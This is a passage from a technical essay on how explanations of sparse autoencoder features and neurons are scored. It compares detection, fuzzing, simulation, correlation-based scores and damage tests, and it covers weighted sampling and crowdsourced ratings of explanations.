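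To justify ignoring strengths, Paulo and colleagues argue that a yes/no predictor could capture most of a sparse feature's variance. This claim fails when strengths vary as much as the constructed feature's. They also note that statisticians model data with many zeros as a mixture of a spike at zero and a separate distribution for the other values. This is a better argument for treating whether a feature fires and how strongly it fires as separate questions. But the statistical model still includes the distribution of nonzero values, and detection and fuzzing test nothing that corresponds to it.

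### Explanations written from strong or mixed examples

Their main experiment, which compared three ways of choosing the texts shown to the explainer, used more than 500 features from autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and also scored them, always on the decile-stratified set. These are the median scores:

| Texts shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
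|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating texts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Texts from all parts of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Control: a random explanation | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Embedding scoring takes less compute. A small model turns the explanation and the texts into lists of numbers, and the score measures how reliably activating texts are closer to the explanation than non-activating texts are. Explanations written from the most strongly activating texts did best on this score. They are usually shorter and more specific, which may make them better search queries.

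The median scores of the methods differ by at most 0.04 in fuzzing and detection, which is small compared with the range of about 0.2 covered by the middle half of the features for each method. Explanations written from the strongest texts were better at rejecting silent texts but missed more of the activating ones, and these two effects partly cancel in the medians. For example, if an explanation rejected 4% more of the silent texts and missed 12% more of the activating ones, its accuracy would fall by only 0.04.

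Paulo and colleagues therefore also plot accuracy for each decile. Accuracy falls as activations get weaker for all three kinds of explanation, most steeply for those written from the most strongly activating texts.

Mixed examples have an advantage partly because the test favors them. EleutherAI's post, which reports the same pattern for GPT-2, points out that scores should be higher when the explainer and the test draw on the same distribution. This isn't a problem if an explanation is supposed to cover every firing, but the experiment can't show that explanations should do so.

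EleutherAI suggests that accuracy declines at the weak end because weak activations tend to have less to do with the "true" feature, especially in smaller autoencoders. But accuracy would also decline if the explainer missed a second meaning that was common among the weak activations.

When Paulo and colleagues also hid the activation values from the explainer, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.75 and the median detection score from 0.74 to 0.73. Neither score could have shown an improvement in describing when a feature fires strongly, so the values may still help an explainer do that.

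### The "buffer" and "food" features

Two features in the paper's appendix show what can go wrong with each way of choosing examples.

| Feature | Explanation written from | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" | The strongest texts | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| "Buffer" | The whole range | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| "Food" | The strongest texts | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| "Food" | The whole range | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The explainer described the "buffer" feature as something that separates or protects, as in chemistry or computing, when it was given only the strongest texts. When it was given texts from the whole range, its description also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. These words have little in common with buffers except their spelling, so the feature seems to have a second meaning, or perhaps it responds to a string of letters. The narrower explanation had a detection score of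 0.74, so it could have missed up to 52 of the 100 activating texts. The broader one scored 0.93, so it missed at most 14.

The texts that activated the "food" feature most strongly led to a clear explanation, which was food and events involving food, often with leftovers. When the explainer was given texts from the whole activation range, it produced a vague description of tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, and this description scored barely above chance.

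Most of this feature's weak activations must have been related to food. An accuracy of 0.89 requires a recall of at least 0.78, so the explanation about food covered at least 78 of the 100 activating texts, although only 20 of the 100 came from the top two deciles. The explainer evidently missed a pattern present in most of the range. An explanation written from mixed examples can therefore score low because of the explainer's error, even if the feature has a simple meaning.

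The two cases are a reason to write explanations from both kinds of examples and test all of them on the whole range. The broader explanation would score higher for "buffer", and the narrower one would score higher for "food".

### Agreement with simulation and with people

Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with simulation on 800 explanations. The Spearman correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection.

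They computed all these scores, including the simulation scores, on decile-stratified texts. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how well fuzzing agrees with OpenAI's score on the usual sample of top and random texts. It also covers explanations of different features, so it doesn't test whether the scores agree on rival explanations of one feature, such as A and B, which simulation and detection rank differently.

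On a smaller set of 100 features, replacing Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator raised the correlation with fuzzing from 0.69 to 0.75 and with detection from 0.31 to 0.38. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from simulators' mistakes.

People also rated 81 explanations on 700 texts, from 1 (unrelated to the text) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens). Each explanation's rating was its average over at least five texts. The Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for the embedding score. With 81 explanations, the margin of error on each figure is more than 0.1, so fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could be chance, but the embedding score is probably a worse match.

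The ratings are also a limited standard because they measure how well an explanation fits a given text. An explanation that is far too broad could still get a 4 on every text where the feature fires.

Explanations written by a person did about as well as Llama's on 100 features, with medians of 0.75 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. In a later comparison by Parkhamchuk and Payne, however, human experts scored far below Delphi. Both comparisons used few features, and the experts in the later one deliberately tried to cover the whole range of activations.

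### What the yes/no answers leave out

Detection can't reward an explanation for conveying strengths. "Landmarks, above all the Golden Gate Bridge" can score at most 1.00, the same as B.

It could even score less, depending on how the scorer reads "above all". The explanation gets 1.00 if the scorer accepts all landmarks, but 0.60 if it accepts only the bridge. Paulo and colleagues' own detection prompt includes a similar example, an explanation about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The sample answers count a text about tackles and guards as a match but not one about a defensive end, so they give the scorer no consistent rule for such qualifiers. Parkhamchuk and Payne blamed qualifiers for the low scores of their experts' explanations.

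Giving every decile the same weight is another choice. It makes each firing count equally, however weak. The accuracy on activating texts could instead be weighted by strength, with the silent texts still making up half of the score. For the constructed feature, the results would be:

| Weight of the firings | A: the peaks | B: all firings | C: the weak activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every firing, as with deciles | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
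| Equal for each level of strength | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Proportional to activation | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Proportional to squared activation | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Which row is right again depends on what the weak activations are and what the explanation is for. If the weak activations are interference, B's score of 1.00 is too high.

Deciles can also be too coarse at the strong end. If lower activations make up 98% of a feature's firings, as Parkhamchuk and Payne found, even the top decile is mostly lower activations. An explanation that perfectly covered only the strongest 2% of firings would score 0.51, the same as the median random explanation.

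Plotting accuracy by decile, as Paulo and colleagues do, avoids having to choose weights. Explanation A would have an accuracy of 1.00 in the top two deciles and 0 in the other eight, so a reader who cares more about the peaks could see that it covers them. For a feature with very rare peaks, the top decile would need to be divided further.

### Random silent texts are easy to reject

In the constructed example of a "don't stop" feature, "stop" occurs only 900 other times in a million tokens, so only about three of 100 random silent texts will contain one of these occurrences. The explanation "the word 'stop'" therefore scores about 0.99 on detection, although nine out of ten of its predicted firings are wrong. The explanation "'don't stop' in song lyrics" covers a tenth of the firings with no false alarms, and it scores 0.55. The two explanations have the same Pearson correlation on all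 the text.

So detection has much the same trouble catching overly broad explanations as the top-and-random sample. Fuzzing is worse at catching them, because a text with no activation can reveal the false positive only if the random marks happen to be on "stop".

Adding more random texts would help only slowly. If a feature is active in one text in 1,000, and an explanation matches all of those texts but also 1% of the texts where it is inactive, then only about 9% of the explanation's matches are correct. Its accuracy on the balanced test set would still be 0.995 on average.

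Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and EleutherAI had already called random counterexamples "a weak signal for precision" in its post. Both suggest using counterexamples that activate features with similar directions in the autoencoder but not the feature being scored. EleutherAI tried this and put the results in an appendix because its method did not properly account for similar features that fire on the same text.

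Delphi's documentation describes another option, searching for silent texts similar in meaning to the activating ones. The explainer also receives some of these texts, so that it can avoid descriptions that fit them. If half of the silent texts in the "stop" test contained "stop" without "don't", the broad explanation's score would drop from 0.99 to 0.75. But a search by meaning might not find such texts, since "stop" can occur in a text on any subject. The score would also depend on the share of difficult texts chosen for the test.

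### What current tools sample

Delphi is the library that grew out of this work. The example settings in an early version used the paper's ten quantiles, 100 activating test texts and 100 non-activating ones. The standard command in the current documentation runs only detection and reports F1 scores. These aren't directly comparable with accuracies: Explanation A has an accuracy of 0.60, but its F1 would be 0.33.

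Chen built test sets with a recent version of Delphi and found that ten of the 50 test examples for each feature had also been shown to the explainer. Delphi resets its random seed before drawing each set of examples, so the two sets overlap. If an explanation fits those ten examples and half of the other 40, its measured recall is 0.60 instead of 0.50, which makes its accuracy 0.05 too high.

Chen also found that Delphi always marks the same position in the silent texts it uses for fuzzing. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever that position is unmarked is right about 98% of the time, averaged over activating and silent texts. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs for GPT-2 features, which use 20 activating texts and five silent ones, have a similar flaw. A rule that checks only whether the middle token is marked scores 0.979 on them, while the language models that scored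 the explanations got 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the code, and found no sign that the language models followed the middle-token cue, though very few texts could have shown this. They may well have relied on the explanations, but a high fuzzing score on such texts is weak evidence of that.

The SAEBench benchmark uses a version of detection in which the test texts cover different activation strengths and include random controls (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025, *SAEBench*). *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reports that the explainer receives ten of the strongest texts and five others, drawn with a probability proportional to their activation. The test has two of the strongest texts, two drawn in proportion to activation and ten random ones, each 21 tokens long.

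Drawing texts in proportion to activation over-represents strong firings. If strengths are exponentially distributed, about half of the draws come from the strongest 19% of firings and only 15% from the weaker half. With two draws per test, about 72% of features would not be tested on any text from the weaker half.

For the constructed feature, the procedure removes the peaks before making these draws, so the test has two peaks, two weak activations and ten silent texts. A and C both score 12/14, or 0.86, and B scores 1.00. An explanation that matches nothing scores 0.71, because most of the texts are silent. Four activating texts are too few to judge one explanation, but SAEBench compares autoencoders by averaging over many features, which reduces the random error but not the bias toward strong activations.

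Other researchers use the name "detection" for a test that deliberately leaves out weak activations. Van der Ben and colleagues have the scorer separate a feature's top-activating texts from random texts that don't activate it. Explanation A would score 1.00 in their version, 0.86 in SAEBench's and 0.60 in the original.

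## Eighteen scores tested with damaged explanations

In the 10,000-token example, Pearson correlation gives the less complete of two explanations the higher score, but that example covers only one invented feature. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores, mostly on real units. They took explanations they had good reason to think were correct, damaged them, and checked whether each score fell. Pearson correlation performed best overall. Spearman correlation, which can give weak activations nearly as much weight as strong ones, failed badly.

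These results answer the criticism of Pearson correlation based on explanations A and B less well than they seem to, because the damage was random, and random damage affects strong and weak activations alike.

### Two kinds of damage

Oikarinen and colleagues treat an explanation as a list of labels, with 1 for each input that fits the explanation and 0 for the rest. A score compares this list with the unit's activations on the same inputs.

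A useful score should penalise explanations that are too narrow as well as those that are too broad. Suppose that a unit fires on dogs and cats. Recall gives "animal" a perfect score, because that explanation covers every firing. Precision gives "dog" a perfect score, because every dog makes the unit fire. Two tests check for these biases without any knowledge of what the words mean:

- In the missing-labels test, each 1 becomes a 0 with a probability of one half.
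- In the extra-labels test, enough randomly chosen 0s become 1s to double the number of labels.

Every score is first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of units in both tests.

The real units came from eight settings, six with image models and two with GPT-2. In the GPT-2 settings, each unit is a model output that predicts one of the 500 most common tokens, so the correct explanation is that token. Oikarinen and colleagues also simulated ideal units, which are either on or off and match their explanation exactly. These fired on as many as half of all inputs or as few as one in 10,000.

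### Five scores that pass

Apart from Pearson correlation, four scores passed both tests:

- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that have both a label and a firing, divided by the number that have at least one of the two. It always puts explanations in the same order as F1.
- Cosine similarity is Pearson correlation without the step of subtracting the averages.
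- AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. To draw the curve, one gradually lowers the cut-off above which a prediction counts as a firing, and plots precision against recall at each step.

A second comparison used units whose meaning is known in advance, such as the outputs of an image classifier. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every unit against every candidate explanation. For example, 1,000 units and 1,000 categories make a million pairs, of which 1,000 are correct. A result of 1 means every correct pair scored higher than every incorrect one, and guessing gives a result near 0. The table shows averages over eight settings for the damage tests and ten for the known units.

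| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell with extra labels | Known units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.841 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.798 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.672 |
| Pearson, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.661 |
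| Spearman, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% | 0.342 |
| Spearman, all inputs | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.085 |

Adding a constant to every activation can sharply lower the result for cosine similarity, a flaw that these averages hide. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in a model of bird species, cosine similarity's result on known units dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while Pearson correlation's stayed at 0.89. They recommend Pearson correlation instead.

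Balanced accuracy gives equal total weight to the inputs on which a unit fires and those on which it is silent, as detection does when half of its test texts are silent. For an ideal unit that fires on one input in 1,000, doubling the number of inputs labeled positive lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.0005. This equal weighting is why detection fails to catch broad explanations.

Pearson came first overall on the known units, but it came second to AUPRC in all three of the ten settings where the labels came from a model that matches images with text. Labelling units this way is closer to how automated interpretability works than using a dataset's own labels.

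Testing on known units also gives an advantage to scores that depend mostly on strong activations. The output unit for one breed of dog will probably activate weakly on similar breeds, which the labels count as wrong, so ignoring weak activations is correct there. Oikarinen and colleagues explain Pearson's lead over the yes/no scores differently. They say that turning activations into yes or no loses information and that no single threshold suits every unit. Both reasons could be true. They also warn that output units may differ systematically from the hidden units that people usually want to explain.

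### Spearman's failure and tied ranks

Most of the real units in these tests never have an activation of exactly 0. That is enough to ruin a rank correlation, as it did for the noisy version of the constructed feature. The ideal units should not have this problem, because their activations are exactly 0 or 1.

Spearman and Pearson correlation should be identical on the ideal units if tied values share their average rank, because all the 0s then get one rank and all the 1s another, which only rescales the values. But for ideal units that fire on 1% of inputs, the missing-labels test lowered Pearson correlation by 0.147 and Spearman by only 0.008, so the Spearman calculation must have given different ranks to tied values.

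So this part of the evidence against Spearman correlation counts only against one way of handling ties. With exact zeros and average ranks, explanation B's Spearman correlation on the 10,000-token example would fall from 1.00 to about 0.71 in either test, so Spearman correlation would clearly pass both. The result on real units still stands and is a good reason not to use the formula on units without exact zeros.

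### Why top-and-random sampling fails

For the top-and-random versions, Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the strongest 0.2% and another 25 at random. They say the failure happens because oversampling strong activations makes Pearson correlation behave more like recall, which ignores false alarms.

A short calculation reproduces most of their result for ideal units. Extra labels can lower the score only if the sample includes at least one of them. If the unit fires on a fraction $q$ of inputs, each random input has a chance of about $q$ of carrying an extra label, so the chance that at least one of the 25 does is

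$$1-(1-q)^{25}$$

The calculated chance that the score falls is 92.8% for units that fire on a tenth of inputs and 22.2% for those that fire on 1%. In the simulations, the score fell in 92.8% and 22.6% of trials for these units, and in only 2.7% for units that fire on one input in 1,000.

The 60.3% for real units is an average over two very different groups of settings. In the two settings with bird images, where every concept is present in at least 5% of the images, the score fell for 93% and 94% of units. In the other six settings, it fell for between 45% and 51% of units.

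OpenAI's version uses 320 random tokens instead of 25 random inputs, which helps somewhat. By the same formula, it would detect a doubling of the labels in 27% of samples for a unit that fires on one token in 1,000, and in 3% for a unit that fires on one in 10,000. Many autoencoder features fire at rates in that range. The "stop" feature fails for the same reason.

The bias toward recall can't fully explain why top-and-random Pearson scored low on known units. In GPT-2 small, it scored only 0.671, while recall itself scored 0.975. Part of the gap probably comes from sample size, since a top-and-random score used 50 inputs, while ordinary Pearson correlation used all 204,800 tokens in the text. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of a biased sample from that of a small one.

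A top-and-random score usually falls when an explanation is replaced with a completely wrong one. Chen gave neurons from OpenAI's release each other's explanations, and the scores from the commercial simulator Jev fell for 334 of 400 neurons (84%). This is below the 90% mark, but many of the original explanations were poor, and replacing a poor explanation with another neuron's doesn't always make it worse.

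Oikarinen and colleagues think that the sampling also explains the findings of *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. The high-scoring explanations in that study had an average F1 of only 0.56. (Explanations assigned at random had an F1 of zero, so 0.56 is far from worthless.)

A bias toward recall is compatible with the low recall in that study because the two papers define recall differently. Oikarinen and colleagues define it as the share of a unit's *strongest* activations that the explanation covers, while the earlier study counted every activation above zero.

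### F1 depends on what counts as a firing

F1, IoU and AUPRC all need a threshold above which a token counts as active. In the 10,000-token example, the threshold can include all 100 firings or only the 20 peaks, which are the strongest 0.2% of tokens. The numbers below are calculated for that invented feature.

| Score | A: the peaks | B: all firings, no strengths | C: the weak activations |
|---|---|---|---|
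| Pearson | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| F1, every firing | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| IoU, every firing | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| AUPRC, every firing | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| F1, strongest 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| IoU, strongest 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| AUPRC, strongest 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

All five of these scores passed both damage tests, yet they give different answers about which explanation is best. With the higher threshold, the F1 scores of A and B swap. Replacing Pearson correlation with F1 to give weak activations more weight doesn't help if the threshold excludes them.

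For each score, Oikarinen and colleagues usually chose the threshold that worked best on a small set of validation units. For hidden units in image classifiers, they fixed it to select the 0.5% of inputs with the strongest activations. Nobody knows the true meaning of those units, so they treated the concept with the highest IoU at that threshold as the "correct" explanation. The damage tests on hidden units therefore started from explanations of the strongest activations and could hardly have shown whether a score neglects the weaker ones.

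*SAEExplainer* (2026) moves further from the zero threshold. Like the earlier study, it tests features on newly generated text, but it records the maximum activation in each text instead of whether the feature fired. In the landmark example, a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge would get 10 and one about another landmark would get 1, whereas a threshold of zero would count both as firings.

### Deleting only the weak labels

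Explanation B labels all 100 firings, so a damage test on the constructed feature naturally starts with it. The table shows how three scores change when different labels are removed or added. F1 and balanced accuracy count every firing. The scores are again calculated from invented numbers.

| Damage to explanation B | Labels | Pearson | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
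| Random half deleted | 50 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Doubled at random | 200 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 50 weak labels deleted | 50 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| All 80 weak labels deleted | 20 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| All 20 peak labels deleted | 80 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Deleting a random half of the labels lowers Pearson correlation, as the test requires. Deleting the same number of weak labels raises it, and deleting all the weak labels turns B into A and raises the correlation to 0.98. Fewer than one random deletion in 1,000 would leave the score as high as it was.

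It is easy to see why Pearson correlation passes. If an explanation labels $k$ tokens with an average activation of $m$, and the unit is sparse, then

$$r \approx \frac{m\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{\sum a_t^2}}$$

Removing a random half of the labels halves $k$ but leaves the average activation $m$ about the same, so the score falls to about 71% of its original value. Doubling $k$ with random extra labels halves $m$, because almost all the extra labels fall on silent tokens, and the score again falls to 71%. Both drops occur whatever the mix of strong and weak activations. Unless the original correlation is close to zero, a sparse unit will almost certainly pass, so pass rates of 99.4% and 99.9% are not evidence that the score gives weak activations enough weight.

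Deleting the weakest labels is different because it raises $m$. The formula implies that removing one label increases the score whenever the labeled token's activation is less than half of $m$. For explanation B, half of $m$ is 1.4 and every weak activation is 1, so removing any one of the weak labels increases the score.

The effect also occurs when firings have more than two levels of strength. For each smooth distribution considered earlier, the next table starts from a yes/no explanation that labels every firing of a sparse unit. It shows how many labels would raise the score if removed individually, and what share of the firings the highest-scoring yes/no explanation would keep.

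| Shape of the nonzero activations | Labels whose removal raises the score | Best explanation keeps | Its score | Score with every firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | strongest 67% | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Half-normal | 31% | strongest 54% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Exponential | 39% | strongest 37% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Log-normal | 42% | strongest 20% | 0.76 | 0.61 |

Even when activation strengths are uniformly distributed, so that no peak stands out, a yes/no explanation scores highest if it leaves out a third of the firings. For the log-normal distribution, it scores highest if it leaves out four fifths.

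The score should rise if the weak activations are interference, but not if they carry a second meaning. A damage test that deletes labels in order of activation strength would at least show how often this question arises on real units, and it would need only the data Oikarinen and colleagues already had.

No published study seems to have run this test. Oikarinen and colleagues did try a more realistic kind of deletion, with 400 units that stand for broad image categories. They kept only the labels of the largest subcategory, as if "animal" had become "dog", and Pearson correlation fell for every unit they tested. But they chose which labels to delete by meaning, not by how strongly the unit fired on the labeled images.

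The closest test is in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), which introduces a new score. A language model reads an explanation and puts three texts in order of activation, one each from the feature's low, middle and high ranges. The score is the share of trials in which all three are in the right order, and random guessing would get one in six.

To check the score, they took 80 synthetic features and wrote a second explanation for each that swapped the high and middle strengths but kept the same firings. Their score was higher for the correct explanation on all 80 features. Predicting activations in steps up to the feature's maximum, much as OpenAI's simulator does, gave the correct explanation the higher score on 67. Yes/no scores did so on at most 22, since the two explanations predict the same firings.

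This tests whether a score falls when an explanation gets strengths wrong, while deleting weak labels tests whether it falls when firings are missing. Pearson correlation detects wrong strengths well in the constructed feature. If an explanation gives the peaks a strength of 1 and the weak activations a strength of 10, its correlation is 0.24, compared with 1.00 when those two strengths are swapped to the correct order.

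The three-text score would not distinguish A from B either. Suppose each trial has one text with no activation, one with a weak activation and one with a peak, and the model guesses whenever the explanation gives no order. With explanation A, the model can pick out the peak but has to guess the order of the other two texts. With B, it can pick out the text with no activation but has to guess which of the other two is the peak, so both explanations score 0.50. The explanation "landmarks, above all the Golden Gate Bridge" scores 1.00. These scores seem fair if the weak activations are milder cases of the same concept.

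The random damage tests have influenced how people choose scores. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of crowdsourced ratings of explanations, criticises earlier studies for showing raters only the most strongly activating inputs, which doesn't test whether an explanation fits the lower activations. It uses Pearson correlation over all inputs instead, because that score passes the tests. Raters therefore judge weakly activating inputs too. But on a unit like the constructed feature, an explanation that covers every firing would score higher if raters wrongly rejected all the weakly activating inputs.

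## Estimating the correlation on all text from a small sample

Pearson correlation passed the damage tests when it used every input but failed them on a top-and-random sample. If the sample is at fault, one remedy is to keep the strong examples but give them less weight than the random ones. Importance sampling does this by weighting each sampled token by one divided by its chance of selection, so a token that had a 1% chance counts as 100 tokens. Anthropic's importance scoring used the same idea, though its weights seem too small.

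### Weighting tokens by their chance of selection

With $w_t$ for the weight of token $t$ and all sums running over the sample, the estimated mean and variance of the activations are

$$\mu_a = \frac{\sum w_t a_t}{\sum w_t}, \qquad \sigma_a^2 = \frac{\sum w_t (a_t-\mu_a)^2}{\sum w_t}$$

The same formulas give $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ for the predictions, and the estimated correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum w_t (a_t-\mu_a)(p_t-\mu_p)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_p \sum w_t}$$

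Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, use nearly the same estimator for images. They correct the mean, then the standard deviation, then the correlation.

In the 10,000-token example, which uses invented numbers, suppose the sample includes all 20 peaks, each with a weight of 1, and 100 of the other 9,980 tokens, each with a weight of 99.8, so that the weights add up to 10,000. The scores then depend on how many of the 80 weak activations happen to be among those 100 tokens.

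| Weak activations in the sample | Share of samples | A: the peaks | B: all firings, no strengths | C: the weak activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 1.00 | 1.00 | no score |
| 1 | 36% | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 4% | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| All 10,000 tokens | | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.19 |

With the weights, one weak activation in the sample is enough to bring B's score close to its true value. Without them, the same sample would give B a score of 0.98. But 45% of samples contain no weak activation, and the weights can't correct for that.

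The weighted sums are right on average, so weighting removes the bias from oversampling the peaks. But the correlation divides one estimate by others, which introduces another bias in small samples. With 100 of the other tokens, B's average score over all samples is 0.77, compared with a true value of 0.61. With 1,000, B scores between 0.59 and 0.66 in about four out of five samples.

A cheaper fix is possible because researchers already know the activation on every token and pay only for the predictions. They could take 20 peaks, 20 weak activations with a weight of 4, and 80 silent tokens with a weight of 123.75. Those 120 tokens give A, B and C exactly the right scores every time.

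This works because none of the three explanations covers silent tokens by mistake. If B also covered 100 of them, its true score would be 0.43, but its estimated score would still be 0.61 in the 44% of samples that contained none of those 100. It is impossible to tell from activations alone which silent tokens an explanation will get wrong.

Reweighting OpenAI's ten-text sample would be even less stable. In the "stop" example, the 320 random tokens represent almost a million, so each gets a weight of about 3,100. The explanation "the word 'stop'" has a true score of 0.32, but the reweighted sample would usually give it 1.00, and a single false alarm would reduce that to 0.04.

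The strongest activations dominate the correlation even when it is estimated perfectly. Importance sampling can correct for a sample with too many strongly activating texts, but explanation A still scores well above B.

### Choosing images for human raters

*Beyond Top Activations*, the crowdsourced study of image classifiers, makes the most developed use of this method. Raters see an explanation and 15 images, and select the images that match. Collecting three ratings for each of 50,000 images would cost about $600 for one explanation of one neuron. Rating a uniform sample is cheaper, but if a concept is present in only 50 of the 50,000 images, 84% of uniform samples of 180 images would contain no example of it.

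The best images to sample are those that contribute most to the correlation, which depends on the labels that the raters have yet to provide. The study therefore gets a rough label $\hat c_i$ for each image from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. With $N$ images, the chance of drawing image $i$ is

$$q_i = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{|(a_i-\bar a)(\hat c_i-\bar c)|}{\sum_j |(a_j-\bar a)(\hat c_j-\bar c)|} + \frac{\gamma}{N}, \qquad \gamma = 0.2$$

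where $\bar a$ and $\bar c$ are the averages over all images. The constant $\gamma$ mixes in some uniform sampling, so that every image can appear even if SigLIP is wrong about it. It also limits the weights. At $\gamma = 0.2$, no image can count more than five times as much as it would in a uniform sample of the same size. The exact value matters little, but some uniform sampling reduced the error by around 10%.

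If the rough labels were perfect, 180 draws under this rule for the constructed feature and explanation B would include an average of 103 draws of peaks, 40 of weak activations and 37 of silent tokens. For explanation A, the averages would be 144, 0.4 and 36. A's raters would almost never see a weak activation, because those tokens contribute almost nothing to A's covariance with the activations. The rule is efficient for estimating Pearson correlation because it favors the tokens that most affect that correlation, so the sample would be a poor one for computing a different score later.

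According to *Beyond Top Activations*, guided sampling needs about one thirteenth as many images as uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy. The gain depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. With 180 images and no rater mistakes, guided sampling cut the average error from 68% of the true correlation to 9% for concepts SigLIP detects almost perfectly. For concepts it can barely detect, the error was still 27%.

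When no such model is available, sampling in proportion to the squared activation, with the same share of uniform draws, still does much better than uniform sampling. On the constructed feature, only five or six of the 180 draws would be weak activations.

### Raters who are wrong a quarter of the time

*Beyond Top Activations* reports that its crowd workers gave the wrong answer for about 23% of images. For rare concepts, an error rate this high lowers correlations so much that rater error alone can reverse the order of two explanations. If one rater labelled the whole 10,000-token example for explanation B, the rater would correctly mark 77 of the 100 firings and wrongly mark about 2,277 silent tokens. B's correlation would fall from 0.61 to 0.08. A's would fall from 0.98 to 0.06, because A applies to fewer tokens and the false marks would outnumber the correct ones by a larger ratio.

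The study uses Bayes' rule to combine several ratings of an image into a probability that the concept is present. The calculation needs the error rate and a prior, the probability before anyone has rated the image. With a prior of 5%, the probability is 66% if all three ratings are positive and only 15% if two of the three are, whereas a majority vote would treat the concept as definitely present in both cases.

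SigLIP can also supply a separate prior for each image. These priors made the results more accurate, but they give the model a lot of influence over what is supposed to be a human evaluation. In Oikarinen and colleagues' first version, the prior could be as low as 0.1%. At the same error rate of 23%, three unanimous raters would raise that to only 4%.

The researchers validated the method on ten neurons with known labels, using 600 images per neuron and nine raters per image. Together, the sampling and the Bayesian calculation cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 40. The main study used 180 images and three raters, which cost $2.16 per explanation. At that size, the expected error with SigLIP's priors was about 20% of the true correlation, so a true correlation of 0.20 would typically come out as 0.16 or 0.24. With a uniform prior, the expected error was about 25%.

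SigLIP's labels without any human ratings had only about 15% more error than the combined method. With a uniform prior, it took around 800 human ratings per explanation to match SigLIP, more than the 540 in the main study. However, the test concepts were relatively clear ImageNet categories, which should suit an image model.

### Which explanations did best

The main study in *Beyond Top Activations* evaluated 1,000 explanations, produced by five methods for 100 neurons in each of two classifiers, at a total cost of $2,160. The average correlations were as follows.

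| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ViT-B-16, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.126 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.102 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.117 | 0.098 | 0.064 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.056 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.069 |

Linear Explanations is Oikarinen and Weng's weighted-sum method, restricted here to a single concept. The study suggests that it performed best because it is the only method that fits the whole range of activations. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use large language models, did no better than the simpler methods. The study attributes this partly to their focus on the images that produce the strongest activations, which leads to overly specific explanations.

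That is plausible, but the winner, Linear Explanations, had other advantages. It minimises squared error, which is close to maximising the Pearson correlation that decided the ranking. It also finds its explanations with SigLIP, the same model used to choose the images and supply the priors. With a uniform prior, Linear Explanations still came first on both classifiers, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant on either. It also came first in a separate test that used the explanations to find neurons that could classify images from other datasets, though in one case by only 0.001.

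The study shows that a few hundred ratings per explanation are enough to compare methods by their average scores over 100 neurons. The standard errors of those averages were around 0.01 for ResNet-50 and 0.02 for ViT-B-16. That many ratings are not enough to rank two explanations of the same neuron unless their scores are far apart. The study also reports only one correlation for each explanation, so it doesn't show how well any method covers weak activations.

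### The same features on five draws

Automated tests are easy to repeat, so researchers can measure how much a score depends on the sample. For each feature, Van der Ben and colleagues drew five sets of ten texts at random from the 100 that activated it most strongly, then generated a new explanation and a new score from each set. The experiment therefore measures only how much a score varies among strongly activating texts.

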